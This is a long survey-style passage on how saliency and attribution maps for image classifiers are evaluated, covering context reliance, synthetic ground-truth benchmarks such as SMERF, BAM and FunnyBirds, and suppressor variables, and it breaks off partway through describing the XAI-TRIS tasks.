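Researchers still disagree about what to call these scores. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) lists the pointing game and IoU as measures of fidelity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* objects that they conflate plausibility with faithfulness, and that a map can have a perfect IoU and still be unfaithful. In *Saliency-Bench*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues call them alignment scores and report faithfulness separately. They found that IoU and insertion scores were positively correlated for every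 saliency method, with coefficients from 0.24 to 0.83. Localisation may therefore be a rough guide to faithfulness when models mostly use the object, but it is least reliable for models that rely on context.

### Removing the premise by construction

One solution is to make images in which the background contains no information about the answer. Arras and colleagues used computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple shapes on a plain grey surface, with questions such as what colour a particular object is. The question determines which object matters, and the surface is the same in every image, so it is reasonable to expect a well-trained network to use the objects. This doesn't prove that the network ignores the surface.

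Another solution is to join several photographs into a grid. In the grid pointing game, four photographs of different classes form a 2×2 grid, and the score for one class is the share of positive attribution that falls in its own cell:

$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in x_i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} \sum_{p \in x_j} A^+(p)}$$

Here $x_i$ is the photograph in cell $i$ and $A^+(p)$ is the positive attribution of pixel $p$. A map that spreads attribution evenly scores 0.25. The whole cell counts as correct, so a map can highlight the snow behind a wolf without lowering its score.

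The grid doesn't fully remove the premise, because the network still processes all four photographs together. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) gives the example of a grid with two breeds of dog, where the second dog raises the score for the first dog's breed. A map that highlights both dogs may therefore be faithful.

Their solution, DiFull, passes each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gives each its own final classifier. A pixel in one photograph then can't affect the score of another, so any attribution it receives for that score must be wrong. Painting over a region gives a weaker guarantee, because the network can still respond to the painted patch. Rao and colleagues also put two photographs of the same class in opposite corners to catch methods that highlight every instance of a class, whether or not the network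 used it.

They tested eleven saliency methods on VGG11 and ResNet-18, with 2,000 maps per method in each setting. They chose photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence, and computed each map at the input, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer. The main results were:

- **Gradient methods** were almost perfect on DiFull, because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is zero. But on the ordinary grid, their input-level maps put positive attribution outside the correct cell nearly as often as inside it.
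- **Grad-CAM** did well on the ordinary grid at the last layer but worse on DiFull, where it highlighted both photographs of the repeated class. It gives each feature map only one weight, so it can't tell which copy of a pattern affected the score.
- **Occlusion** did well on DiFull, since hiding a disconnected photograph changes nothing. RISE did poorly in all settings, because its random masks hide relevant and irrelevant pixels together.

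The choice of layer accounted for much of the difference between methods. At the last layer, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were about as good as Grad-CAM on the grid. Grad-CAM normally explains only the end of the network, which is an easier task. Blurring the maps also helped, and on VGG11, heavily blurred Integrated Gradients maps from the input layer beat Grad-CAM maps from the last layer. However, blurring slightly lowered scores on DiFull because it spread attribution into the disconnected photographs.

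Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) found similar patterns on seven convolutional networks in a longer study, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*. One version of LRP did best on the grid, but they also showed that LRP can give high attributions to pixels that have no influence on the output. They describe DiFull as a necessary but not sufficient condition. It can't show whether the attribution within a cell is right, so a method could pass while giving the wolf attribution that belongs to the snow around it, or the reverse.

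In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a network that could not use the lower part of its input image. Most methods in the Grad-CAM family still gave positive scores to that part.

### Measuring context with the maps themselves

In *Lost in Context*, Adhikari and colleagues used the attribution share in the opposite direction. They didn't assume that the model uses the object and then grade the map. They used the map to estimate how much the model relies on context, by calculating the context's share of the attribution:

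$$V_C = \frac{\sum_p a_p (1 - m_p)}{\sum_p a_p} = 1 - V_O$$

The five models were a standard ResNet-50, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-9, a ResNet-101, an EfficientNet and the vision transformer ViT-Base. The five saliency methods were Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Guided Backpropagation, Score-CAM and FullGrad. Score-CAM weights each feature map by the class score the model gives when that map masks the image. FullGrad adds up gradient maps from all the layers. Every saliency map explained the model's top prediction, correct or not.

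The researchers used the ImageNet-9 background swaps and built a second dataset, ImageNet-CS, which degrades the original background instead of replacing it. They used object outlines from an existing dataset to add fog, snow, motion blur, noise or pixelation to the background only, and kept the 10,149 images in which context filled more than 30% of the picture. When they applied the same five effects to their ImageNet-9 images, average accuracy fell by 2 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing or blacking out the background lowered it by 9 to 15 points.

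With Score-CAM, the context's share was above 60% for the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-9 and below 40% for the standard one. Adhikari and colleagues conclude that models with more training data rely less on context. The background swaps support this conclusion, because they reduced the ImageNet-9 network's accuracy more. But that network's share stayed above 60% in every version of the images, including those with a black background. Those images have no scenery to explain the share, so it does not directly measure how much the network uses scenery.

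For the standard ResNet-50, the context's share was about 20% higher in misclassified images than in correctly classified ones on ImageNet-9, and about 10% higher on ImageNet-CS. Faithful maps might show this difference. If the network misclassifies a bird because the background comes from another class, a map of the wrong prediction should highlight the background.

Changing the background hardly changed the share in correctly classified images. The researchers suggest that saliency methods are poor at identifying irrelevant context. However, the model classified these images correctly across the different versions, so the background probably mattered least in them. A faithful map could therefore also stay much the same.

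### Why would a blank background get attribution?

Most surprisingly, the context's share of the importance was over 30% even on a black background, where Adhikari and colleagues had expected it to be close to zero. It was similarly high when they filled the background with noise or an average value, and they saw the effect in both convolutional networks and transformers. They concluded that saliency methods give importance to context regardless of its content, and compared this with earlier findings that such methods highlight suppressor variables.

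Coarse maps could produce much of this result without any suppressor. For example, if a 112-pixel-square object sits in the centre of a 224-pixel-square image, and the map comes from a 7×7 grid of 32-pixel cells, the object touches a block of 5×5 cells. A map that highlights those cells equally puts 51% of its attribution outside the object. Even if the map weights each cell by the fraction the object covers, 20% still falls outside. Smoothly enlarging the map to the size of the image can spread the attribution further. Cells beyond the object's edge can also respond to the object itself, because each cell depends on a wide area of the image.

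The size of the background also matters. If the background fills 70% of an image and each of its pixels gets a fifth of the attribution of an object pixel, its share of the attribution is 32%. That share is not close to zero, but it is less than half the 70% expected by chance. By Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' measure, this is a lift of less than 0.5, so the map mostly avoids the background.

Adhikari and colleagues found that the context's share was similar for objects that filled 30 to 50% of the image and for those that filled less than 20%. This complicates both explanations, because attribution that spills over an object's edges and a faint, even layer of attribution should each give small objects a larger context share. They may still account for part of the 30%, but something else would have to offset the effect of size.

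It is also possible that the blank background affects the output, even though it contains no information. Many networks subtract an average colour from the image first, so black becomes a strongly negative value rather than zero. A black background also gives the object an unusually clear outline, and the pixels on both sides of an edge help to define a shape. Black patches changed the predictions of Jain and colleagues' ResNet. If the background changes the score, it should receive some attribution.

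The deciding control is to measure directly how the blank area affects the score of the class that the map explains. The experimenter would keep the object and a margin at least one map cell wide, vary the colour of the blank area beyond it, and record the score. They would then recalculate the context's share for that outer area alone, which removes most of the spill at the edges. If the score changes, the attribution there may be faithful. If the score stays the same for many colours and patterns but the area still gets substantial attribution, the saliency method is probably at fault.

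Testing a method on a network whose output can't depend on the outer area, as in DiFull, would show how much attribution the method puts there when the true influence is zero. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' result suggests that the Grad-CAM family could put well above zero there. Adhikari and colleagues may therefore be right that the methods misplace attribution, even if suppressors are not the reason. Guided Backpropagation would be a useful comparison because it works at the pixel level instead of enlarging a coarse grid. If it puts as large a share of its attribution in the outer area as Score-CAM does, coarse maps can't be the whole explanation.

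## Do saliency methods recover a context dependency that was built in?

For ordinary photographs, nobody knows in advance what a model uses, so some researchers build in a known dependency. They choose a rule for labelling images, generate images that follow it, and train a network on them. They then test the network on new images to confirm that it learned the rule. Finally, they compare its saliency maps with the regions the rule uses, which serve as the ground-truth attribution.

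The test on new images is essential. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the features that determine the label in the data from those that influence the model's output. A faithful map should show the features that influence the output, and the experimenter knows what those are only if the network learned the intended rule.

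### Seven rules for a letter and two boxes

*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) starts with the example of a model that detects baseball bats. The model might rely on the bat itself or on the presence of a hitter and a glove. The paper's benchmark, SMERF, replaces the bat with a letter, and the hitter and glove with a 10×10-pixel box and a 4×4-pixel box. All are white and appear at random positions on a black 64×64-pixel image. The letter can be A, B or missing, and each box can be present or absent, which gives 12 combinations.

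The researchers trained a separate small convolutional network on each of seven rules, then measured its accuracy on several hundred new images of each combination:

| Type of rule | An image gets label 1 if | Combinations used | Lowest accuracy on any combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| One region | the large box is present | 12 | 100% |
| One region | the letter is B | 8 | 100% |
| Two regions | both boxes are present | 12 | 97% |
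| Conditional | with the large box: the small box is present; without it: the letter is B | 10 | 91% |
| Conditional | with the small box: the large box is present; without it: the letter is B | 10 | 95% |
| Conditional | with the small box: the letter is B; without it: the large box is present | 10 | 90% |
| Conditional | with the large box: the letter is B; without it: the small box is present | 10 | 92% |

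Some rules use fewer than 12 combinations because they can't label an image that lacks a letter.

Kim and colleagues scored each map by the attribution share (their "attribution focus level") of the relevant objects and of the irrelevant ones. The rest of the attribution lies on the background. A method succeeds if the relevant share is above 0.5 and fails outright if the irrelevant share is larger than the relevant one.

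They preferred these scores to intersection over union (IoU), which keeps only the highest-ranked pixels. In their example, every pixel of a relevant object has an attribution of 1 and every pixel of an irrelevant object has 0.8. The relevant share is 0.75 and the irrelevant share is 0.24, but IoU is 1 for the relevant object and 0 for the irrelevant one, the same score it would get if it had no attribution.

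### Working through a conditional rule

Under the first conditional rule in the table, the small box decides the label when the large box is present, and the letter decides it when the large box is absent. The next table shows which objects Kim and colleagues counted as relevant in five kinds of image, and what the label would be if one of the boxes were missing.

| Visible objects | Label | Counted as relevant | Label without the large box | Label without the small box |
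|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, small box | 1 | Letter | – | 1 |
| B, large box | 0 | Large box | 1 | – |
| A, large box | 0 | Large box | 0 | – |
| A, both boxes | 1 | Both boxes | 0 | 0 |
| B, both boxes | 1 | Both boxes | 1 | 0 |

In the fourth row, removing either box changes the label, so the network has a joint dependency on the two boxes. The third row is more like a substitute dependency. The rule assigns label 0 because of the large box, but the letter A would give the same label if the box were missing. Removing the large box in the last row also leaves the label unchanged. In these two cases, a map that attributed little to the large box would be wrong according to the rule, but a removal test might well support it.

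This ambiguity doesn't explain the worst results. For this rule, 13 of the 15 methods (counting variants) had their lowest relevant share on images with a B and a large box, where the rule and the removal test agree on which feature matters. Removing the box changes the label and removing the letter doesn't, but most methods put more attribution on the letter.

A correct map could still give the letter some attribution. Suppose the network gives label 0 a score of 0.5 when neither object is present. The Shapley values for label 0 are then 0.75 for the box and −0.25 for the letter, because the network predicts label 1 from the letter alone. Even in absolute values, the box has 75% of the total, so the map passes. All 15 methods had a relevant share below 0.5.

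### Results on the simple and complex rules

When one region decided the label, most methods put more than half of their attribution on that region on average. The exceptions were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation. For both single-region rules, only one variant of DeepLIFT succeeded on every combination that contained both relevant and irrelevant objects. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activity with its activity on a baseline image.

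All methods did worse on the two-region and conditional rules. Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT averaged close to the 0.5 threshold, while Grad-CAM fell further. Only LRP-Epsilon succeeded on every such combination for one of these rules, the one that requires both boxes. No method did so for any conditional rule.

Irrelevant objects also drew attribution away from relevant ones. A network that uses only the large box should treat an image the same with or without a letter in it, but adding a letter lowered the relevant share for every method. Across the single-region rules, the relevant share fell and the irrelevant share rose as images contained more objects. This shift barely affected IoU, for the reason given above. Real street scenes contain far more irrelevant objects than these images do.

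SMERF comes close to comparing working models that use the same kinds of image differently, which the sanity checks did not do. Integrated Gradients was among the better methods, but in Kim and colleagues' examples, its maps highlighted nearly every object whichever rule the network had learned. In one image, the large box looked most important even for networks that did not need it for that image. Someone could not have worked out the rules from these maps alone.

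The plain gradient passes the randomisation tests, because its maps change with the weights, but it still does badly here. Even for the single-region rules, less than half of the attribution lay on the region that decided the label.

The 0.5 threshold is demanding, however. The large box covers only 2.4% of the image, so a map that puts 30% of its attribution there still falls short, even though that is about 12 times the share expected by chance. The black background also helps gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, because neither can assign attribution to black pixels. The plain gradient can assign attribution to them, which may partly explain its poor score.

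Kim and colleagues' results on natural backgrounds fit this explanation. They replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, kept the same rules, and compared each method's score on its worst combination. Every method scored far below 0.5, even when a single region decided the label, and the complex rules were harder still. Larger networks (AlexNet and VGG16) showed the same gap between simple and complex rules. Training a network to resist adversarial changes to its input improved the gradient and SmoothGrad maps for the simple rules, but the complex rules remained harder for all methods.

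### Finding the smallest context that restores a label

Most of the methods in SMERF were designed to explain a whole prediction. Grid Saliency, the method that Hoyer and colleagues developed for networks that label every pixel, can instead search only the context. The user selects an object, and the program replaces everything else with a flat colour. It then looks for the smallest part of the context that it must restore for the network to label the object as confidently as before. This is the smallest-mask search already described for classifiers, with the loss of confidence averaged over the object's pixels:

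$$M^* = \arg\min_M \; \lambda \lVert M \rVert_1 + \frac{\big\lVert R \odot \max\big(f_c(x) - f_c(x_M),\, 0\big) \big\rVert_1}{\lVert R \rVert_1}$$

Here $R$ marks the object's pixels, $f_c$ gives the score for class $c$ at every pixel, and $x_R$ is the image of the object alone. The image $x_M = x \odot M + x_R \odot (1 - M)$ is $x_R$ with the context inside $M$ restored.

If the object alone is enough to support the label, the best mask is empty. Grid Saliency can therefore reveal a joint dependency, but it misses a substitute dependency because it never hides the object. It also searches only for context that supports the label, so it would miss context that counts against it.

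To test the method, Hoyer and colleagues made 64×64 images of texture-filled handwritten digits on a background with one texture in the top half and another in the bottom half. In the strongly biased datasets, a particular background texture appeared if and only if a particular digit did. In the weakly biased ones, the texture always accompanied that digit but also appeared with others. They built both versions for 50 pairings of digit and texture and trained segmentation networks on them. On images without the bias, the networks performed worse on the biased digit, and the drop was larger for those trained on strongly biased data. This confirmed that the networks had learned to use the texture.

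The main score was the share of the context's attribution that fell in the half with the biased texture, so guessing would score about 0.5. Grid Saliency scored above 0.9 for both strong and weak bias. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients scored close to 0.5.

A second score measured how much attribution the context received overall, to test whether a method could at least detect that the network used the context. Integrated Gradients did about as well as Grid Saliency for the biased digits. But it also gave high values for unbiased digits, so a user would need to choose a threshold to tell the two kinds of digit apart. The gradient and SmoothGrad results depended heavily on which texture carried the bias.

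Hoyer and colleagues tested their own method on a benchmark that suits it, because the network depends on a texture in one half of the image and Grid Saliency searches for the context that a network depends on. They also adapted the rival methods. In particular, their version of Integrated Gradients took absolute values and left out the multiplication by the input, so we can infer little about the standard method from its score. However, they averaged the gradient maps down to the same coarse resolution as their own maps, and Grid Saliency did similarly well with three networks and a range of settings.

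They then applied it to Cityscapes, a dataset of street photographs, using 500 validation images. This table shows how much of the context's attribution fell on bicycles and buildings:

| Correct label | Network's label | Bicycle | Building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rider | Rider | 22% | 11% |
| Rider | Person | 10% | 24% |
| Person | Person | 3% | 22% |
| Person | Rider | 18% | 13% |

The pattern makes sense if the network uses a bicycle as evidence of a rider. But nobody built this dependency in, so there is no known answer to compare the maps with. Riders mistaken for pedestrians may also have had less of a bicycle in view. Hoyer and colleagues compared the maps for each class as a whole with a uniform band around the object. For riders, the attribution shifted from road, vegetation and buildings to bicycles, but they give no such baseline for the errors. The sample was also small, with only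 39 images qualifying for the class-level analysis of riders.

In another photograph, the network labelled part of a cow as a horse, and the map highlighted the road. When the researchers removed all the context, the network labelled the cow correctly. This confirms that the context caused the mistake, although removing only the road would have been a better test of the map.

### Two classifiers for the same photographs

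Pasting photographed objects into photographed scenes produces more natural images. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, combined ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, with ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Their benchmark, BAM, has 1,000 images of every pairing, so the object does not predict the scene. They trained one ResNet-50 to classify the object and another to classify the scene.

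| Test images | Accuracy at naming the object | Accuracy at naming the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Object in scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

With ten classes, guessing gives 10% accuracy, so each classifier needs one part of the image but not the other. A good method should give the object much more attribution for the first classifier than for the second. Grad-CAM showed the largest difference among the methods that produce maps. TCAV, which measures a classifier's sensitivity to a concept such as "dog" but produces no map, did slightly better.

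The researchers also created a spurious correlation by pasting dogs into every image of some scene classes, and adjusted its strength by changing the number of classes. When dogs appeared only in bamboo forests, removing them lowered accuracy on that class from 97% to 78%. When they appeared in all ten classes, accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%. The effect changed abruptly, with drops of 14 to 21 points when up to six classes had dogs and almost none when seven or more did. Grad-CAM's attribution to the dog followed this change closely, whereas Guided Backpropagation always outlined the dog.

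Yang and Kim's other tests measured false positives, where a method highlights something unimportant. In one test, when a method explains the scene classifier, a pasted object should get less attribution than the scenery it covers. In another, they adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until the dog barely affected any of the classifier's scores, although it still looked like a dog. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best on both tests. Most of the other methods, in over 80% of images, gave the altered dog much more attribution than the scenery it replaced.

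The gradient's good result here is consistent with its failure in SMERF. BAM compares the attribution of one region across two images, so noise spread evenly over both has little effect, whereas SMERF requires most of the attribution to lie on a small object. The gradient also did poorly on BAM's comparison between the two classifiers.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues object that BAM compares models with each other instead of measuring how accurate a single map is. Kim and colleagues point out a limit that matters more for context, which is that a single region decides the label in BAM, as it does in a later experiment by Adebayo and colleagues that also combined objects and backgrounds. BAM can therefore show whether a method distinguishes a classifier that uses the object from one that uses the scene, but not whether the method recognises a classifier that needs both.

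### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses computer-generated birds with removable parts. Each of its 50 invented species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. The program can render the same bird without its beak, for example, leaving no grey patch. The training set also includes birds with missing parts, and every species that matches the remaining parts counts as a correct label. The edited images therefore resemble the training data, which avoids the main weakness of ordinary removal tests.

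The correctness score compares two rankings of the bird's five parts, one by how much removing each part lowers the class score and the other by each part's importance in the saliency map. If $\bar{\rho}$ is the average rank correlation, the score is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\bar{\rho}$, so 0.5 means no correlation on average. Completeness measures whether a map includes the parts that matter and leaves out those that do not. Contrastivity measures whether the map for each of two species highlights the parts that the bird in the image shares with that species.

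Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and method and found that correctness was the common weakness. The highest correctness score was 0.79, for RISE on a vision transformer, which corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.58. Integrated Gradients on a ResNet-50 scored 0.59, a correlation of 0.18. The ranking of methods also changed with the network. On VGG16, RISE had an average score of 0.78 and gradient times input had 0.69, but on ResNet-50 RISE was slightly behind, with 0.62 against 0.64.

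Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, ran the benchmark again with newer methods. AblationCAM weights each feature map by the effect of switching it off, and IIA extends Integrated Gradients to the network's inner layers. ConEx, their own method, builds its map from recognisable concepts such as "yellow beak". The scores below are all for ResNet-50:

| Method | Year of test | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
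|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 2023 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM | 2023 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Grad-CAM | 2026 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| RISE | 2023 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| RISE | 2026 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Score-CAM | 2026 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| AblationCAM | 2026 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| IIA | 2026 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| ConEx | 2026 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.92 |

ConEx had the best scores of the six methods that Elisha and colleagues tested, and they describe it as the state of the art on this benchmark. But they left out Integrated Gradients, whose 2023 scores for completeness and contrastivity were higher. The two sets of scores may not be fully comparable, since Grad-CAM's contrastivity differs by 0.10 between them. ConEx also had an unusual advantage, because for this test they gave it the beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail as its concepts, the same parts that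 the benchmark scores. Even so, its correctness corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.28.

Low correctness scores could be partly due to the benchmark itself. Removing one part at a time treats the parts as if they acted separately, and Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that this need not be true of the real network. A few parts are often enough to identify a species, so the others may act as substitutes. The "true" ranking would then depend on small differences between the effects of removing each part.

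FunnyBirds also contains almost no contextual dependency. The backgrounds include random objects that carry no information about the species. For nearly all the networks, removing a background object lowered the class score by less than 5% in at least 99% of cases. A saliency method could therefore do well on the whole benchmark and still be unable to show that a classifier relies on the background.

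### Is the ground truth right?

Training a network on data that follow a rule does not guarantee that the network uses the rule. Different networks can fit the same data equally well in different ways, which Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. For this reason, *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs its synthetic data with networks whose weights the researchers set by hand. They then know for certain how each network uses its inputs, but these networks may differ from trained ones.

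With trained networks, confidence in the ground truth depends on how thoroughly the experimenter checks the network. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places six kinds of geometric shape on busy scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books, with different scenes for training and testing. Its ground truth rests on the reasonable assumption that the network uses the shapes. SMERF checks every combination, which is stronger evidence, but it checks only labels. A network can label an image correctly with or without the letter B while the letter still shifts its score, so a map that gives the letter some attribution isn't entirely wrong. Hesse and colleagues avoid the assumption by measuring each part's effect on the network directly, but their answer depends on how they measure it.

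Another worry is that planted features are conspicuous, so a saliency method that highlights anything conspicuous would seem to find the dependency. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested for this with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and a translucent watermark. The watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one training set, on half of each in a second, and on none in a third. They then added the watermark to test images and measured how much attribution its area received, relative to the image average.

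The networks learned different things about the watermark. Those trained with it mostly on dogs scored 0.92 on test images where it was also mostly on dogs, but 0.79 on images where it was equally common on cats and dogs (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Yet all five saliency methods highlighted the watermark for all three kinds of network. Whether the test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in attribution, while what the network had learned about the watermark explained at most 3%. An edge detector produced maps similar to those from the saliency methods.

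Not all of this counts against the saliency methods. Networks that had never seen a watermark scored 0.90 on clean images and 0.85 when the watermark appeared mostly on dogs, so the watermark influenced their output and a faithful map could highlight it. The networks trained with equally common watermarks are better evidence, because their accuracy was nearly the same on all three test sets. They might still have used the watermark's area as a suppressor, to cancel the watermark's effect on the animal. But a researcher who had tested only the first kind of network would have seen the watermark highlighted and concluded that the method had found the shortcut.

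The experiment also showed that saliency methods can miss evidence that comes from something being absent. The watermark was always in the same place and mostly on dogs, so its absence was evidence for "cat". On images without the watermark, that area received only about average attribution. Kim and colleagues' rules raise the same problem, because a network may need to check that a box is missing, but the researchers counted no region as relevant to its absence.

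### How far the results carry over

Yang and Kim argued that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones, though passing doesn't guarantee that it will work on real photographs. Kim and colleagues regard SMERF scores as a rough upper limit on performance in more realistic settings, and their results with stadium backgrounds support this. But the same test can be easy for one method and hard for another. Black backgrounds help methods that multiply by the input, while a 4×4-pixel box is very hard for Grad-CAM because its maps are coarse. A failure in SMERF is therefore better evidence about how a method handles several interacting regions than about how it would rank on photographs.

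The models in these studies are very different from current large models. They range from networks with a few layers to ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, and each learned a narrow task from data that the experimenters controlled. Nobody can check a large pretrained model on every combination of features it might use. Its dependencies on context are also likely to be more varied than those in SMERF, and several may affect one prediction. The benchmarks are therefore good reason to doubt that a map shows everything a large model uses, but they aren't enough to predict how often such maps will mislead.

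*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) includes 130 object recognition models with 18 kinds of built-in reliance, including reliance on the background. A setting on each model controls how strong the reliance is. The models were built to evaluate an AI agent that investigates models, but they could also be used to test whether saliency maps change as the reliance grows.

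*Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) instead studies dependencies that already exist in ImageNet classifiers. It selects regions of real photographs that raise the class score when some parts of the image are visible and lower it when others are. Such a region is hard to describe with a single number. If it adds 2 to the score in half of the cases and subtracts 2 in the other half, its average contribution is zero, the same as for a region that the model ignores. The paper compares Shapley values with the least core, another rule from game theory, on a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16. It cautions that the results describe the selected images, not ImageNet in general.

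## Which parts of the context should a correct explanation highlight?

People who agree on what a model computes may still disagree about what its saliency map should show. The clearest examples are suppressors, such as the white wall that helps the tomato classifier correct for the colour of the lamp. The wall affects the output, but it is no redder behind ripe tomatoes than behind unripe ones.

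### The case for leaving suppressors out

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that a map should not highlight the wall. They want saliency methods to have the statistical association property, which means that a feature $X_j$ gets a clearly non-zero attribution $e_j$ only if it is statistically associated with the label $Y$:

$$e_j \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y$$

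The symbol on the right means that knowing the feature's value changes the probability of some label. The rule works in one direction only, so a map may leave out an associated feature that the model ignores. The rule also allows a map to highlight features that are spuriously correlated with the label. If every wolf in the data stands in snow and no husky does, snow is associated with the label, so a map may highlight it.

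The argument depends on how people read maps. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a blood marker whose normal level differs between men and women, for a disease equally common in both. A model can diagnose the disease more accurately by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex. A clinician who sees that sex was "important" may wrongly conclude that it affects the risk of disease. Wilming and colleagues believe people usually read explanations this way, but they did not test this.

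Haufe and colleagues' Example A shows why a good model needs such features. The label $Y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and there are two features:

$$X_1 = Y + H_1, \qquad X_2 = H_2$$

$H_1$ and $H_2$ are noise with variances $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$ and correlation $c$. $X_2$ alone says nothing about the label, but it helps to estimate the noise in $X_1$. The best linear classifier adds up $w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$ and predicts +1 if the total is positive. Scaled to unit length, its weights are

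$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha\,\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}, \qquad \alpha = \Big(1 + \big(\tfrac{c\,s_1}{s_2}\big)^2\Big)^{-1/2}$$

With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the weights are about 0.70 on $X_1$ and −0.71 on $X_2$. The unrelated feature, $X_2$, has a slightly larger weight in absolute value than the informative one. Adding it to a classifier that uses only $X_1$ raises accuracy from about 87% to about 97%.

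Haufe and colleagues suggest that lighting, weather and objects that partly hide the subject could act as suppressors in photographs. Suppose a classifier has to tell zebras from horses, and many of the animals stand behind fences. Fences are equally common with both animals, so they are not associated with the label. But the bars make dark stripes across a horse, and the fence visible on either side of the animal can help the classifier discount those stripes.

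### What does it mean to use a feature?

In Example B, $X_2$ is independent of the label $Y$, and $X_1 = Y - X_2$. A classifier that adds the two features recovers the label exactly.

Suppose $Y$ is 1 and $X_2$ is 0.3, so $X_1$ is 0.7 and the output is 1. If someone edits the input and changes only $X_2$ to 0.8, the output rises to 1.5. But if $X_2$ changes to 0.8 in the world, before anyone measures the features, $X_1$ falls to 0.2 and the output is still 1. Haufe and colleagues write in the same paper that interventions on $X_2$ would not affect the output and that removing or manipulating $X_2$ makes the classifier less accurate. Both statements are true because the first refers to changes in the world and the second to edits of the input.

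"The model uses this feature" can therefore mean several things:

| Possible meaning, in Example B | $X_1$ | $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Editing only this input changes the output | Yes | Yes |
| The model is less accurate without it | Yes | Yes |
| Changing it in the world changes the output | Yes | No |
| It is statistically associated with the output | Yes | No |
| It is statistically associated with the label | Yes | No |

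In a photograph, the effect of a redder wall on the classifier also depends on why the wall is redder. A warmer lamp reddens the wall and the tomato together, so the classifier's correction still works. Pink paint reddens only the wall, so the classifier subtracts too much red and may call a ripe tomato unripe. Editing the wall's pixels has the same effect as the paint.

### Which methods highlight suppressors?

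Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, calculated what common methods do in Example A. These methods all give the suppressor a non-zero attribution when the two noise terms are correlated:

- gradients, and methods such as Guided Backpropagation that reduce to the gradient on a linear model
- Integrated Gradients, LRP and LIME
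- SHAP, whether or not it accounts for correlations between features
- counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change to the input that would change the prediction
- permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values across examples and measures the loss in performance
- partial dependence plots, which show the average output at each value of a feature.

For most of these, the reason is that the gradient of a linear model is its weights. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives each feature its weight times its value, so the suppressor gets $-0.71\,x_2$ in the example above.

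Removal tests behave in the same way. When Wilming and colleagues removed the suppressor by setting its weight to zero, the expected squared error rose by $\alpha^2c^2s_1^2$. With the same noise values, that is about 0.25, compared with 1.02 for removing the informative feature. A removal test would therefore score a map higher for giving the suppressor some importance. Haufe and colleagues see this as a flaw in the tests.

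A few methods give the suppressor a score of exactly zero. The simplest is the linear activation pattern, the covariance between each feature and the model's output. In Example A it is about 0.91 for $X_1$ and 0 for $X_2$. PatternNet and PatternAttribution extend the idea to neural networks. FIRM measures how much the model's average output varies with a feature. All of these methods use statistics from the data as well as the model.

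Wilming and colleagues compared many of these methods on 100 datasets, each with 1,000 images of 8×8 pixels. The label affected the upper left and lower left corners, and an unrelated distractor affected the upper left and upper right. A linear classifier could therefore use the upper right corner to cancel the distractor in the upper left. SHAP, LIME, LRP and permutation importance all highlighted the upper right corner in maps averaged over many images. LRP and permutation importance assigned it more importance than the lower left, where the label's signal was free of the distractor.

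Wilming and colleagues scored how well each averaged map separated pixels related to the label from the rest, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6, while FIRM and the pattern-based methods came close to 1 when the signal was strongest. However, the PatternNet and PatternAttribution maps for a single image hardly resembled that image. Wilming and colleagues suggest that the training data as a whole dominates these maps, which is a drawback for someone trying to understand one prediction.

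### Suppressors in image benchmarks

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended this work to neural networks and 64×64 images. The networks had to classify images containing T-shaped and L-shaped blocks. There were four tasks:

- **Linear:** a T in one fixed place or an L in another, added to the background.
- **Multiplicative:** the same shapes, but multiplied with the background.
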